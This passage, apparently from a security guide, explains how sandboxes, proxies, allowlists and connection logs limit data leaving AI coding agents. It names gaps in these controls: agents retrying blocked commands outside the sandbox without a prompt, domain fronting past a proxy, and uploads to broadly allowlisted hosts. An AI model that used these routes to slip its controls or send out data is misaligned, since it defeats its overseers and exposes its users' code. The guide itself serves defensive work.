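The first three controls would not have stopped the upload in the example, because they apply only to commands and the agent's own client sent the upload. Claude Code's file tools, web fetches and MCP servers also run outside its sandbox. Anthropic suggests running the whole Claude Code process in a container or virtual machine to put everything behind one boundary. An employer's firewall can similarly cover the entire workstation.

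Codex's proxy setting is easy to misread. If an administrator gives commands network access but leaves the proxy off, the commands can connect anywhere. Turning on the proxy while network access is off has no effect.

A log of refused connections adds evidence that a traffic monitor lacks. Copilot's warning includes the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it, which answers two of the questions in the worked alert. A refusal is equally visible whether the program tried to send a 40-byte key or a 50 MB archive. The log doesn't show what the program would have sent, and many refused connections are harmless, such as a package's attempt to report its own installation.

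When a connection is blocked, Claude Code includes the host's name in the command's result, so the model can see it and may retry the command outside the sandbox. In the mode that skips permission prompts, the retry runs without asking the user. Administrators can disable these retries. Where they haven't, a blocked connection followed by a successful one to the same host is worth investigating.

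OpenAI (2026) describes how it combines the two approaches for its own staff. Its policy allows expected hosts, blocks `pastebin.com` and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Codex can export each decision to allow or refuse a connection, along with prompts and tool results. When the company's endpoint software raises an alert, an AI triage agent reads these records to work out what the user asked for, and the security team reviews its conclusion. OpenAI doesn't report how often the triage agent is right.

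### Why approved hosts still need watching

An allowlist doesn't control whose account receives the data at an approved host. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can create a path for leaks, and the screenshots that agents posted from personal accounts got out that way. Storage hosts carry the same risk on a larger scale. Cursor advises customers to allow only the exact name of its artifact bucket, because `*.s3.us-east-1.amazonaws.com` would allow access to every bucket in that Amazon region. Docker's "Balanced" preset allows cloud services by default, so it might have allowed traffic to the Singapore bucket.

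Claude Code's proxy also relies by default on the host name that the program supplies. Using domain fronting, a malicious program can give the proxy an approved name and put a different one inside the encrypted request. If both sites share a server, the request may reach the unapproved one.

Rules that include the path are more precise than a list of domains, which couldn't have separated Grok Build's repository uploads from its model calls because both went to the same host. Docker's rules can match a web request's path and method, although the proxy has to decrypt HTTPS traffic to read them. Cursor's local sandbox, however, ignores paths.

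A company that approves only its model vendor, its code host and a package registry avoids most false alarms about new destinations, but an agent can still upload a whole repository to any of the three. To notice a large upload, the company still has to compare upload totals for the approved hosts with the baseline.
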